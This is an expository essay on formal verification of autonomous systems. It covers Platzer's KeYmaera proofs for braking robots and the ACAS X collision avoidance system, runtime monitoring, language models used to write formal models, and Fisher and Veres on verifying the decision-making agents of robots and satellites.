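Fisher was fairly optimistic about the longer term. When Muehlhauser asked about machines that could replace factory workers, taxi drivers and soldiers over several decades, she expected a combination of model-based design, program synthesis (generating code from a specification), methods for combining components safely, and simplex architectures to make such machines safe enough, although she said this needed substantial further research. Her plan was to start with simple components and build more complex systems from them. Of the four techniques, only the simplex architecture deals directly with a large neural network that engineers did not assemble from simple components.

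Fisher accepted Muehlhauser's theory that verifiable systems have to be built more serially, but corrected his wording. "Parallelize" usually refers to programs running at the same time, and she said that both writing and running code in parallel are easier without high assurance. Her programme's experience suggests that the difficulty varies a great deal. Fisher and colleagues compare the seL4 microkernel with CompCert, a verified compiler that took only three person-years to write and prove correct. They think CompCert took less work partly because a compiler runs in separate stages, so its proof could consist of about ten independent proofs, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend closely on each other. A team could work on those ten proofs at the same time once it had agreed on what each stage receives and produces.

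## André Platzer on proofs that depend on a model of the world

The tank proof assumes that the pipe lets in at most 3 litres a second, and the theorem about the F-16 filter assumes that the aircraft behaves like its model. André Platzer, then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had developed a logic and a theorem prover for proofs of this kind. Much of his exchange with Muehlhauser is about whether such assumptions are true.

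Platzer works on hybrid systems, in which discrete computation and continuous physical motion interact. A train's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the train moves continuously. He told MIRI that engineers can't understand the computation and the motion separately. A program that never crashes may still apply the brakes too late, and the brakes' effect depends on when the program applies them.

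Early in Platzer's doctorate, somebody showed him a model of the European Train Control System. Its designers had chosen critical values, such as the point at which a train starts to brake, more or less at random after a few simulations. With that braking point, the trains in the model collided as soon as their speed went up a little. A braking point is safe only for certain speeds, brakes and reaction times, and Platzer wanted a disciplined way to find out which. He designed differential dynamic logic partly for this purpose, and his prover KeYmaera is based on it.

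### One formula and a braking robot

The typical formula in this logic has the form

F → [α] G.

It means that if F holds at the start, G holds after every run of α. α is a hybrid program, which describes both the controller and the physics. The controller makes a decision, the machine moves for a while according to its equations of motion, and the cycle repeats any number of times. A run may end at any moment, so G has to hold at every moment along the way. The program can leave choices open, for instance by letting an obstacle move in any direction at any speed up to a limit, and the proof has to cover every choice.

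Suppose a robot drives at v = 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at b = 5 m/s². It stops in v/b = 2 seconds and covers v²/2b = 10 metres, so G (no collision) requires a gap of more than 10 metres when braking starts. The proof uses the invariant that the gap is always larger than the stopping distance, v²/2b. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate v, and so does the stopping distance, because v falls at the rate b. The difference between them therefore stays the same, so a gap remains when the robot stops. This proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion, which is a great help when the robot drives along curves.

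If the obstacle approaches at 2 m/s during the 2 seconds of braking, it covers another 4 metres, and the robot needs 14.

Control delay adds more. A controller may take up to ε seconds to react, and it may just have told the robot to accelerate at A. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot facing obstacles with a top speed of V may accelerate or choose a new curve if

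gap > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

The first two terms add up to the 14 metres. The rest cover the distance the robot and the obstacle travel during the delay, and the extra distance the robot then needs to brake because it has gained speed. If the gap is too small, the robot has to brake along its current curve, which an earlier check has already shown to be safe. The table applies the condition to the example robot, with A = 2 m/s².

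| Case | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| No delay | 14.0 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 15.7 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 22.8 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 32.2 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s, brakes half as strong | 30.2 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s, obstacles up to 5 m/s | 22.1 m |

Mitsch and colleagues proved the condition for all values of its parameters at once, whereas the designers of the train model had tested only a few values and had no formula for when a value became unsafe. KeYmaera found 85% of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the crucial invariants.

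### What counts as safe

The proof shows only that the robot is standing still if a collision happens, because no robot can prevent a person from walking into it. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety, and they also proved weaker and stronger properties.

| Property | What the proof establishes | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never touches an obstacle | They never move |
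| Passive safety | The robot is never moving when a collision happens | They have a known top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | They also have known brakes and reaction times |
| Crossing an intersection | The robot has a way to get across | They keep moving at some minimum speed |

A passively safe robot may stop right in front of a forklift that can no longer brake in time. The friendly version prevents this by adding V²/2bₒ + τV to the gap, where V is the obstacle's speed, bₒ its braking deceleration and τ its reaction time. For an obstacle that moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within a second, this adds 4 metres.

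The last row is a liveness property. To prove it, the authors had to assume that the obstacle does not stay stopped in the intersection forever, because nobody could get across if it did.

### Flaws that proofs revealed

Platzer told MIRI about two cases in which verification found mistakes that ordinary engineering had missed. One concerned a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. Its developers had followed best practice for safety-critical systems and had checked the controllers themselves, but they still had doubts and approached the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Yanni Kouskoulas of the laboratory used KeYmaera to find and fix two subtle flaws. The system's inertia caused a timing error, and in certain geometrical positions the controllers acted and counteracted incorrectly.

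The case shows that review and testing can miss such flaws, and neither flaw involved bad sensors. It isn't evidence of how often a careful team leaves them behind, because the developers already had doubts about this robot.

The other case was a mobile robot. Platzer's group watched a dry run of another team's unverified controller, and the robot sometimes hit obstacles. In a simulation, the verified controller vetoed the unsafe commands long before a collision. The other team had treated every obstacle as fixed and relied on fast sensing. Platzer's group had made the same assumption in its first model. When the group changed the model so that obstacles could move freely, the proof failed until somebody added a limit on their speed, so nobody could overlook that assumption.

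The group recommended accounting for moving obstacles, but the unverified robot still collided. Its software now assumed that other agents could move and walls could not. This reasonable-sounding assumption can fail when something the robot could not see before comes round a corner, because from the robot's point of view the edge of the wall suddenly starts to move.

A month earlier, postdocs in Platzer's group had complained that the verified controller was too cautious and avoided narrow doorways. Platzer was briefly baffled, then realised that its behaviour was correct, even though nobody had programmed it to deal with corners. In the model any obstacle may move, including the nearest visible point of a door frame, so the robot has to be slow enough to stop if that point moves towards it.

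Mitsch and colleagues give figures for such doorways. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds may pass 25 centimetres from a fixed door frame at up to 0.61 m/s. If the frame counts as an obstacle that could move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.12 m/s. Another robot, with stronger brakes but twice the reaction time, must not go through at all if obstacles can move at 2 m/s. Platzer said his industrial partners did not find the controller overly conservative in the conditions they had in mind, but judging by these figures, it probably would be in others.

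The proof's result about corners followed from a broad assumption about what an obstacle could do, which the designers of the other robot had not made. This shows an advantage of modelling what obstacles could do instead of what they usually do. An engineer could have thought of the corner without a proof, but Platzer reports that most of the people he later talked to in universities and industry had not.

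### Aircraft and a table of 38 million points

When Platzer spoke to Muehlhauser, his group was working on ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent collisions between airliners. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the analysis. Two aircraft count as nearly colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To prevent this, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 instructions about climbing or descending, such as to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more.

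Its designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and gave a large penalty to near collisions and a small one to each alert. A computer then worked out in advance which instruction has the best expected result in each situation. The scores fill two tables, one with 698,819 points and the other with 38,053,125. In flight, the system looks up the nearest points and interpolates between them.

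Checking each point directly was infeasible, so Jeannin and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds at which an instruction is safe, and proved in KeYmaera that a pilot who follows it under those conditions will avoid a near collision. They then compared these safe regions with the advice in the table.

For example, suppose two aircraft at the same height fly head-on and come 1,000 feet closer every second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that rate in just over 3 seconds, after gaining 39 feet. It is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds, and by then the other aircraft is about 5,600 feet closer. Adding the 500 feet of horizontal separation gives 6,100 feet, or about one nautical mile, so the instruction is safe if the aircraft were at least that far apart at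 the start.

The result depends heavily on what the pilot does first.

| Assumption about the pilot | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 1.0 nautical mile |
| Flies level for 5 seconds, then reacts | 1.8 nautical miles |
| May accelerate downwards at a third of g for 5 seconds, then reacts | 5.0 nautical miles |

Jeannin and colleagues used the most cautious of these assumptions for ordinary instructions. They proved parts of the table safe, found situations in which following the advice could lead to a near collision, and passed both results on to the developers. The system may correct its advice a few seconds later, so a mismatch is not always an error. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the proofs to advice that is acceptable only if a later instruction can still correct it, and uncovered further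 unexpected behaviour. Some unsafe advice also results from a deliberate compromise, since pilots would not accept a system that interrupts them too often.

These proofs go further than those about neural networks for ACAS Xu, a related system. The ACAS Xu proofs show what the network advises in a certain region, but not that an aircraft following the advice stays clear of the other aircraft.

But the model assumes that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known perfectly and that neither aircraft turns. It also assumes that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight paths by correctly noting that most planes fly straight most of the time, but accidents may well happen when they don't. The proof also assumes that pilots follow the system's advice, so it does not cover situations like the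 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, which happened after the older warning system and air traffic control had given conflicting instructions.

The analysis of ACAS X also took "non-negligible effort", according to the abstract of a project to make KeYmaera faster on AI-based systems. Kumar (2016) summarises the project, which had a recommended grant of $200,000, in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*. Few robots have as many users as ACAS X, which the abstract says was worth the effort because it would be in use all over the world.

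### Levitt's argument for decision theory

Muehlhauser asked both Platzer and Klein about a passage Levitt published in 1999. Levitt expected robots to work on roads and in homes, where unpredictable events are routine and stopping for each one would be impractical or even unsafe. Commercial robots mostly relied on control theory, which requires engineers to model possible events in advance so that the robot has a response ready. Because nobody can model every object and event in an open environment, Levitt concluded that robots would need to go beyond control theory and make decisions. Muehlhauser took this to mean that autonomous programs will eventually have to use decision theory, which compares actions by the value and probability of their outcomes.

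Platzer agreed that robots face an uncertain world and that decision theory might be useful, but told MIRI that Levitt's argument against control theory fails. Levitt rejects control theory because it needs models, but decision theory needs more of them, and Platzer did not accept that "the cure to using models is to use more models". To use decision theory, the robot's designers have to model the possible actions and set values for the outcomes. They also need starting probabilities, a model of how perception changes these, and the cost of each action.

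He also thought such decisions would be harder for a robot than Levitt suggested. Levitt thought it would be enough to assign values to a few classes, such as roads, traffic signals, humans and animals. Platzer replied that even planning problems that look simple can take far too long to solve, and that a correct decision is useless if it comes half an hour late. He therefore wanted robots to have safe responses that engineers had verified beforehand. On assigning values, he cited ACAS X, whose designers used decision theory. He had seen an interim version that was optimal by its own scores but that nobody would have wanted, even though it may seem obvious that avoiding collisions matters most.

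Klein answered the same passage with his point about designing for whole classes of obstacles. The robot proof is a precise example, since it covers any obstacle that moves no faster than V. Klein also told MIRI that a self-driving car doesn't have to be perfect, only a lot safer than human drivers, which he considered a much simpler problem. It is also a different kind of problem, because whether a car has fewer accidents than people do is a statistical question that a proof about its braking can't settle alone.

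Platzer's reply refutes the claim that decision theory avoids the need for models, but not the weaker claim that robots in open environments need probabilities as well as limits. A car on a two-lane road might drive at v = 25 m/s, brake at b = 8 m/s² and meet other cars travelling at V = 25 m/s. Even without any delay, passive safety would require it to stay v²/2b + V·v/b = 39 + 78 = 117 metres from every car that might turn towards it. Oncoming cars pass within a few metres, so a car that obeyed this condition could not use the road.

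Its designers have to assume that oncoming drivers stay in their lane, which is nearly always true. How far to rely on that assumption depends on probabilities and on what is at stake, and decision theory deals with both. So Levitt had a point about what robots need, but decision theory doesn't remove the need for modelling.

Platzer said the right model may be deterministic, probabilistic, nondeterministic or adversarial, depending on its purpose, and he wanted logics that let engineers switch between them without starting again. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) returns to ACAS X using hybrid games, in which an opponent can make some of the choices.

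### Two kinds of doubt

Muehlhauser also brought up a 2013 paper by John Rushby of the research institute SRI, *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*. Rushby separates two reasons to doubt a safety argument. Logic doubt is about whether the reasoning is correct, and epistemic doubt is about whether the knowledge of the world behind it is correct. Logic doubt covers an algebra mistake in the robot designers' formula for the gap, while epistemic doubt covers a mistaken belief that the brakes achieve 5 m/s² on a wet floor.

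Platzer thought that people could eliminate doubt about the logic, and his group has worked on it since. According to Creighton's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), the correctness of a result depended on some 66,000 lines of code in the first KeYmaera, but depends on only about 2,000 in its successor, KeYmaera X. This core contains about 50 axioms, according to Platzer's *Research Interests of André Platzer*. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, because the core rejects wrong steps. This puts KeYmaera X in a much better position than the bug-prone neural-network verifiers.

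Some doubt about the logic remains because KeYmaera X passes questions about real arithmetic to outside programs, such as Mathematica and Z3, that are not part of the 2,000 lines.

Klein used Rushby's paper for a calculation. He told MIRI that verification raises the probability that a system is perfect but can't protect it from physical events, such as a component overheating or somebody dropping the system into a volcano. He said verification may not make much sense if even the best possible system would be right only about half the time.

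Suppose verification raises the chance that a design is correct from 90% to 99%, and that an incorrect design always fails. If a correct design works 99.9% of the time, verification cuts failures from about 10.1% to 1.1%. If a correct design works only half the time, it cuts them from 55% to 50.5%. Verification removes nearly nine-tenths of the failures in the first case and less than a tenth in the second, as Klein suggests. But preventing 4.5 failures in every hundred uses could still justify the expense if each failure would kill someone.

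Klein's examples also don't quite fit what Platzer means by epistemic doubt. Engineers may know exactly how often a component overheats, and then their model is right even though the world is random. The corner was a worse problem because the designers didn't know their model was wrong, so they had no probability to put into a calculation.

### Whether the model is right

Platzer concluded in MIRI's interview that verification reduces the correctness of such systems to whether people got the model right. This leaves much less to check. In the train example, someone who doubts the design has to examine only a short list of assumptions instead of every speed and braking point.

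But "the model" has to cover more than physics. Platzer mentions that the designers may have written down the wrong safety property. The software on the robot must also do what the model's controller does. Mitsch and colleagues cite another team that proved a C program correct for the same navigation method but argued about the robot's motion only on paper. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues covers the motion but not the C program, so a complete argument needs to cover both.

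Numbers calculated from a proved formula can still be wrong. The 2016 version of their paper has a table of the gaps a robot needs when obstacles move, but it repeats the five figures for fixed obstacles. When the robot and the obstacles both move at 1 m/s, the table gives a gap of 0.61 metres, but the proved condition gives 1.70 metres.

Platzer had two hopes for validation. One was to test the model, as chip designers do, by proving ordinary properties that are not needed for safety, such as that a robot that keeps braking ends up standing still. If its designers forget to state that brakes cannot push a robot backwards, a robot braking from 10 m/s in their model will be reversing at 5 m/s after three seconds. The safety proof might still succeed, but a proof that the robot comes to rest would fail and reveal the mistake.

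He also wanted what he called deep assumption tracking, in which engineers record every assumption along with the conclusions that depend on it. He thought unstated assumptions tend to have the worst consequences, either because somebody gets them wrong or because other people don't know about them. A formal proof helps because it fails until its assumptions are sufficient, as happened with the speed of obstacles, but it can't establish whether those assumptions are true. For example, the formula includes b for braking, but the engineers have to consider how a wet floor would affect it.

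This is manageable for a robot in a warehouse. Proposals to verify a general AI against a model of the world would need a far longer list, because the model would have to include people.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

Every model differs from reality to some extent, so Mitsch and colleagues recommend checking the model during operation. Their tool, ModelPlex, uses a proof to derive a monitor from the verified model. The monitor compares two successive sets of readings and checks whether any run of the model could lead from one to the other. If not, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. The monitor in a simplex architecture checks whether the machine is still in a safe state, while ModelPlex's monitor can also detect when the grounds for calling that state safe no longer hold.

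Suppose the model in the braking example allows obstacles to move at up to 2 m/s, and one comes 50 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second, a speed of 5 m/s. The monitor then makes the robot brake. If the gap is 15.7 metres when braking starts, the robot hits the obstacle after about 1.4 seconds while still moving at more than 3 m/s. Braking is sensible, but the proof doesn't show that it is safe, because the proof covers only slower obstacles. Mitsch and colleagues say that monitoring ensures that the safety proofs carry over to the real robot. This is true as long as the readings fit the model, and after that the monitor can only limit the damage.

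The method is still in use. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X and runtime monitoring to a controller in Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles.

A verified model can also limit a system that learns. Platzer told Kamburjan in *On The Relationship of AI And Programs* (2023) that the learned part can be responsible for optimality while the symbolic part, which reasons with explicit facts and rules, is responsible for safety. The robot proof already allows this. The robot's navigation method discards every speed and curve that would not leave enough room to stop, then chooses the remaining one that best serves its goal. The proof doesn't depend on how it chooses, so a neural network could make that choice.

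This division works only if some of the safe options are also useful. The designers of ACAS X could not separate the two aims this way, because fewer alerts meant less safety.

In 2018 Platzer was planning systems that would use several models. He told Creighton that a car cannot determine whether the driver ahead is looking for a parking space, in a hurry or about to change lanes. The car should therefore have a model for each possibility and comply with those that best explain its observations. But its safety again becomes a matter of probability if it follows only the most likely model, and it may hardly move if it takes only actions that are safe in all of them.

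### Language models as modellers

Writing a physical model takes an expert a long time. Platzer and others have tested whether a language model can do it instead. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) used 20 hard problems about motion from undergraduate textbooks and problem sets. The language model had to turn an English description of each problem into a formal model, written in a logic related to Platzer's. A program then worked out what the formal model implied and compared this with the known solution.

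OpenAI's o3 solved 70% of the problems in the best of five attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 45% and GPT-4o solved 20%. No system solved the remaining six. The best attempts at those six might have been correct, but they were too complex for the checking program. The results are a year old and stronger language models have appeared since, but a better model would not by itself remove the checker's limits.

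The mistakes in one example are more instructive than the scores. The task is to find the average speed of a point that covers half of a distance at speed v₀, then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. Kabra and colleagues show a formal model that looks right but allows each stage to last zero seconds, in which case the point covers no distance and every average speed fits. Even with that case ruled out, the model did not match the textbook solution, 2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂), which depends on the unstated assumptions that the distance is not zero and that v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive.

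Such an error could be dangerous in a safety proof. Kabra and colleagues note that changing a single inequality can turn a correct model into one that has no runs. A prover would then accept the claim that every run is safe, because there are no runs that could make it false.

The checker found these mistakes because somebody had given it the right answer. Nobody has the right answer for a new robot, but people can compare the model's predictions with measurements from test runs, which Kabra and colleagues count as an advantage over formalising pure mathematics. Test runs cover only the situations people thought to try, so they could still miss a mistake that appears only in other situations.

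Language models may make the proofs themselves easier to produce. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) presents a method for using them to prove theorems in KeYmaera X, and applies it to five case studies without adapting it to each. This is fairly safe because KeYmaera X's small core rejects any wrong step a language model suggests.

Kabra and colleagues also look forward to machines that write formal models of unfamiliar situations from their own sensor data and then derive a justified response. That would answer Levitt's objection that nobody can supply all the models in advance. But the machine would rely on a model that no person had checked, in the kind of situation where the model is most likely to be wrong.

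## Michael Fisher and Sandor Veres on verifying the part of a robot that decides

Platzer's braking robot may choose any speed and curve that leaves it enough room to stop, and his proof doesn't cover how it chooses. Michael Fisher, then a professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool, wanted to verify how a robot makes such choices. He had developed a method for this with Louise Dennis and several other colleagues, including Sandor Veres, the control engineer from Sheffield. Muehlhauser questioned Fisher and Veres separately.

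### A small agent on top

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a design with three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as an aircraft's engines and sensors. Above it, control software handles continuous tasks, such as flying to a destination, and may contain neural networks. At the top, a small program makes the important choices. Once this program has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the program intervenes only if something goes wrong or the destination changes. Fisher adds in MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* that lower modules also do the planning. The top program requests plans from them and chooses between the ones they return.

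Engineers can test the hardware in the real world, analyse the control software with mathematics and simulation, and formally verify the top-level program that makes decisions. Formal verification is feasible for this program because it rarely handles exact measurements. The control software may read a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the program above it only receives a report of whether a thruster is broken.

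The program at the top is a rational agent, whose explicit beliefs, goals and intentions are the reasons for its choices. Its beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers call this the BDI approach, for beliefs, desires and intentions.

Michael Fisher had only anecdotal evidence of how common the layered design was, since it is hard to find out how commercial systems work internally. Engineers in the aerospace and car industries had given him the impression that the design was spreading. He was less sure about robotics, but he had noticed robots with a "governor" that permits or blocks each action the robot proposes.

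### Checking every combination of beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give a short agent program for a car's cruise control. Its goal is to drive at the speed limit. Slightly simplified, its rules are:

- If the car is below the limit, the gap ahead is safe and the driver is touching neither pedal, accelerate.
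- If the car reaches the limit, hold the speed.
- If the gap stops being safe and the driver is not braking, brake.
- If the driver presses the accelerator, the gap is safe and the driver is not braking, accelerate.
- If the driver brakes, brake.

Every condition here is one of the agent's beliefs, so "the gap is safe" means that the agent believes the gap is safe. The property to prove is that the agent accelerates only when it holds that belief.

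The agent can receive four beliefs from outside: that the gap is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. It may or may not hold each one, which gives 16 combinations.

| Does the agent believe the gap is safe? | Other beliefs | Combinations | Can the agent accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 8 | No |
| Yes | The driver is braking | 4 | No |
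| Yes | The driver is only accelerating | 2 | Yes |
| Yes | Neither pedal, below the limit | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Neither pedal, at the limit | 1 | No |

The agent never accelerates in the first row, as the property requires. If the programmer had left the gap out of the accelerator rule, the model checker would have returned a counterexample in which the driver presses the accelerator while the gap is unsafe.

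An agent's next action can also depend on its goals and half-finished plans, so the table alone is not a proof. The model checker therefore runs the agent's actual program and, each time the agent acts, explores every combination of beliefs that might come next. Ten actions allow 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) sequences of these combinations, but so many lead back to the same states that the checker soon runs out of new ones.

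This method complements Platzer's. The condition for a safe gap comes from a KeYmaera proof in which the car may choose any permitted acceleration. Dennis and colleagues added a goal and, in a version with several lanes, the British rule that drivers keep left unless overtaking. They proved that the agent still obeys the safety conditions of the KeYmaera model. Michael Fisher told MIRI that his approach adds detail about the discrete steps within a hybrid system.

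### Beliefs that may be false

Fisher, Dennis and Webster prove that the agent never chooses an action it believes will lead to something bad, whereas an ordinary safety proof establishes that nothing bad ever happens. They do this because no model of the real world is exact, the problem Platzer faced, and because people judge each other in the same way. Someone who considers all the information they have and competently makes the safest choice is judged to have acted safely, even if the result is bad. After an accident, investigators could check whether the agent knew about the danger or was, as the article puts it, "innocent".

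They also see an advantage for certification, because regulators could inspect an agent's intentions. Regulators cannot do this with a human pilot, so they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe.

Dennis and colleagues write the requirement as □ B ¬bad, which means that the agent must always (□) believe (B) that nothing bad is happening. But they paraphrase this as never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker because an agent with no belief either way would also satisfy it. The cruise control meets a strict standard because it must believe the gap is safe before it accelerates. An agent that only avoids what it believes to be unsafe could accelerate whenever its sensors gave it no information.

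Even the strict property does not establish that the agent's beliefs are true. If the radar fails and always reports a safe gap, the cruise control can drive into the car in front without violating anything in the proof. A mistake in calculating the gap would have the same effect. The formula for a safe gap that Dennis and colleagues print leaves out a term for the car's own speed during its reaction time. For a car that travels at 30 m/s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s², brakes at 5 m/s² and reacts within half a second, the missing term amounts to 21 metres. The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the program, but the proof about the agent would hold either way.

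Fisher, Dennis and Webster treat whether the agent's beliefs are accurate as a separate question, which other methods have to answer. The answers can then be combined with the proof about the agent. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. The model checker shows that if the robot never believes it has seen anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the survivor stays still, the robot will find the survivor. The last assumption is necessary because a survivor who can walk might move into a square the robot has already searched.

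### Satellites with broken thrusters

The group's most detailed example is a team of satellites flying in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and if one line bursts, the agent should switch to the other. The developers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted faults, and on physical models that they pushed off course by hand. Dennis and colleagues then verified the agents on an ordinary laptop.

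| What may happen | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing breaks | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One particular thruster may break | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of the three thrusters may break | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader directs four satellites | They are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
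| The leader changes the formation | They are in a line, after each time it believes they are in a square | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each result depends on stated assumptions, for instance that the planning software always returns a plan, that switching fuel lines repairs the thruster, or that the other satellites always respond to the leader.

The checker checked only about one to seven states a second because it runs the real program instead of a simplified model. Dennis and colleagues call the technology "very slow". They wanted to extend the result in the second row to all three thrusters but could not construct the necessary set of states in reasonable time. So their proof that the satellite copes with a broken thruster assumes that the other two keep working.

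They also assumed that the agent reasons instantly, so its beliefs change only when it acts, but a real satellite might receive word of a problem halfway through a decision. They did not consider corrupted messages or hostile satellites.

The checker nevertheless found gaps that the tests had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that breaks after the satellite has abandoned its manoeuvre, or for one that breaks again after a repair. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, failed proofs also showed that a satellite could try to go to two places at once if it received new orders while recovering from a fault.

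The programmers had not originally written this code with verification in mind, so it is a partial exception to Kathleen Fisher's rule about existing code. But they had already separated the agent from the control software and documented all the information that could pass between them, which Dennis and colleagues found particularly helpful.

The group also verified an agent for an unmanned aircraft against three of Britain's Rules of the Air. One rule says that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right if there is a danger of collision. Another says that an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. Taken literally, these rules conflict when two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The group's formal version applies the aerodrome rule only to turns made for navigation, so an aircraft can still turn right to avoid a collision. A human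 pilot would probably make that exception without thinking, but the group had to write it into the formal version. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say verification can help expose such inconsistencies in the rules.

### Reasons the system can state

Muehlhauser's 2013 post treated transparency mainly as being able to see into a system and understand it. Michael Fisher set a more specific requirement, that a rational agent must have "explicit reasons for making the choices it does" and should be able to explain them if necessary. Pulina and Tacchella's verified network would not meet this requirement because their proof bounds the network's output without giving a reason for it.

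*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) shows how such explanations could work. Its example is a hypothetical rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. An agent makes the decisions, neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects, and a separate program answers questions. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the program looks up the beliefs and plans behind the choice and answers that there was an obstacle on the way to B.

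An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The program then has the agent consider the instruction without carrying it out, and reports which rule prevents the move. This is a useful test before deployment, but unlike the model checker, which covers every combination of beliefs, it covers only the questions inspectors think to ask.

Both explanations go back only as far as the agent's beliefs. If the vision network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the rover would still report an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the picture to the operator, who could then catch the mistake. They had not yet built their proposed design.

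### How many rules

Muehlhauser also asked Michael Fisher about scale. Fisher thought that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but that proof methods scale less well, so the agent should be as small as possible. He hoped that a good logical language would reduce a system comparable to Muehlhauser's 100,000 nodes to 1,000 rules, or even 100.

The satellite examples support what he said about proof, since three thrusters were already too many for the stronger result, but they give some reason to doubt what he said about readability. The satellite tried to go to two places at once because of subtle interactions between its goals and plans, and an engineer could have read each rule and still missed them. A program with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one with 100,000 has about five billion. People can probably still read any one of 100,000 rules,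 but that doesn't mean they understand what the whole program will do. So readability is also a reason to keep the agent small.

### Probability, time and belief

Muehlhauser then asked whether systems with human-like general reasoning, several decades in the future, would need something more flexible than logic in the top role, or whether a logical agent could keep it. Michael Fisher expected a logical agent to keep the role but to become more complex and perhaps include several kinds of reasoning. His group was working on ways to verify agents that deal with probabilities and time.

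He illustrated the difficulty with a robot that receives a request. Engineers might want to prove that it replies within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 80%, which already combines probability with time. They might also want to prove that, with a probability of at least 80%, the robot believes somebody has made the request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. The second property would distinguish a robot that ignored the request from one that tried to answer but had a faulty speaker. In 2013 the group could verify either an agent's beliefs or probabilities, but not both together, and he said researchers had not studied such combinations of logics in much detail.

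Probabilities matter because sensors make mistakes. If each reading is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An agent that can't tolerate a wrong reading will therefore soon act on a false belief, however well engineers have verified its rules.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) made some progress on this. It describes agents that a program automatically translates into a form that a probabilistic model checker can handle. The agent can also use the checker while running to compare the likely consequences of its options. This makes its choices better informed, but the checker still has to be given probabilities, and these may be wrong.

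Michael Fisher's answer about the top role also leaves a difficulty, because if lower modules do the planning, they also do much of the thinking. Suppose a planner offers a hospital robot three ways to treat a patient, and the agent picks one that it believes to be safe. The agent's rules can be simple and fully verified, but whether it picks a safe treatment depends on the component that produced that belief. In more general systems, that component will more often be a learned one whose judgments nobody can verify.

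### Veres on sensors, training and morals

Veres liked agents that reason using beliefs, intentions and rules of behaviour because people can understand and control them more easily. In his exchange with MIRI, he said that digital computing is deterministic apart from some effects of running programs in parallel, so the same inputs produce the same response. But sensors may be unreliable, which makes the robot's behaviour partly random.

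Determinism helps engineers reproduce a failure, but it matters less for verification. A model checker can handle a random choice by following every branch, and a trained neural network is usually deterministic, but that doesn't make it easy to verify. Veres identified a more important obstacle, which is that more intelligent robots can handle more complex surroundings, and this complexity makes it harder to verify all their possible responses.

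Designers therefore need to reduce a complex environment to a manageable set of concepts that the agent can reliably use. For the satellites, "thruster x is broken" works well because fuel-line pressure reveals a break. A robot that helps an elderly person at home might need a concept such as "she would want me to call a doctor", which no instrument measures. Veres said "the jury is still out" on whether reliable abstractions are always possible in practice.

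He hoped that engineers would soon be able to buy standard agents and program or train them further before deploying them in a particular robot. If the training only makes the robot better at recognising a broken thruster, the original proof still applies, because it covers every combination of beliefs, but if the training changes the agent's plans, someone has to run the model checker again. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had not dealt with learning in any detail, but they were interested in agents that check a new plan against their safety requirements before using it.

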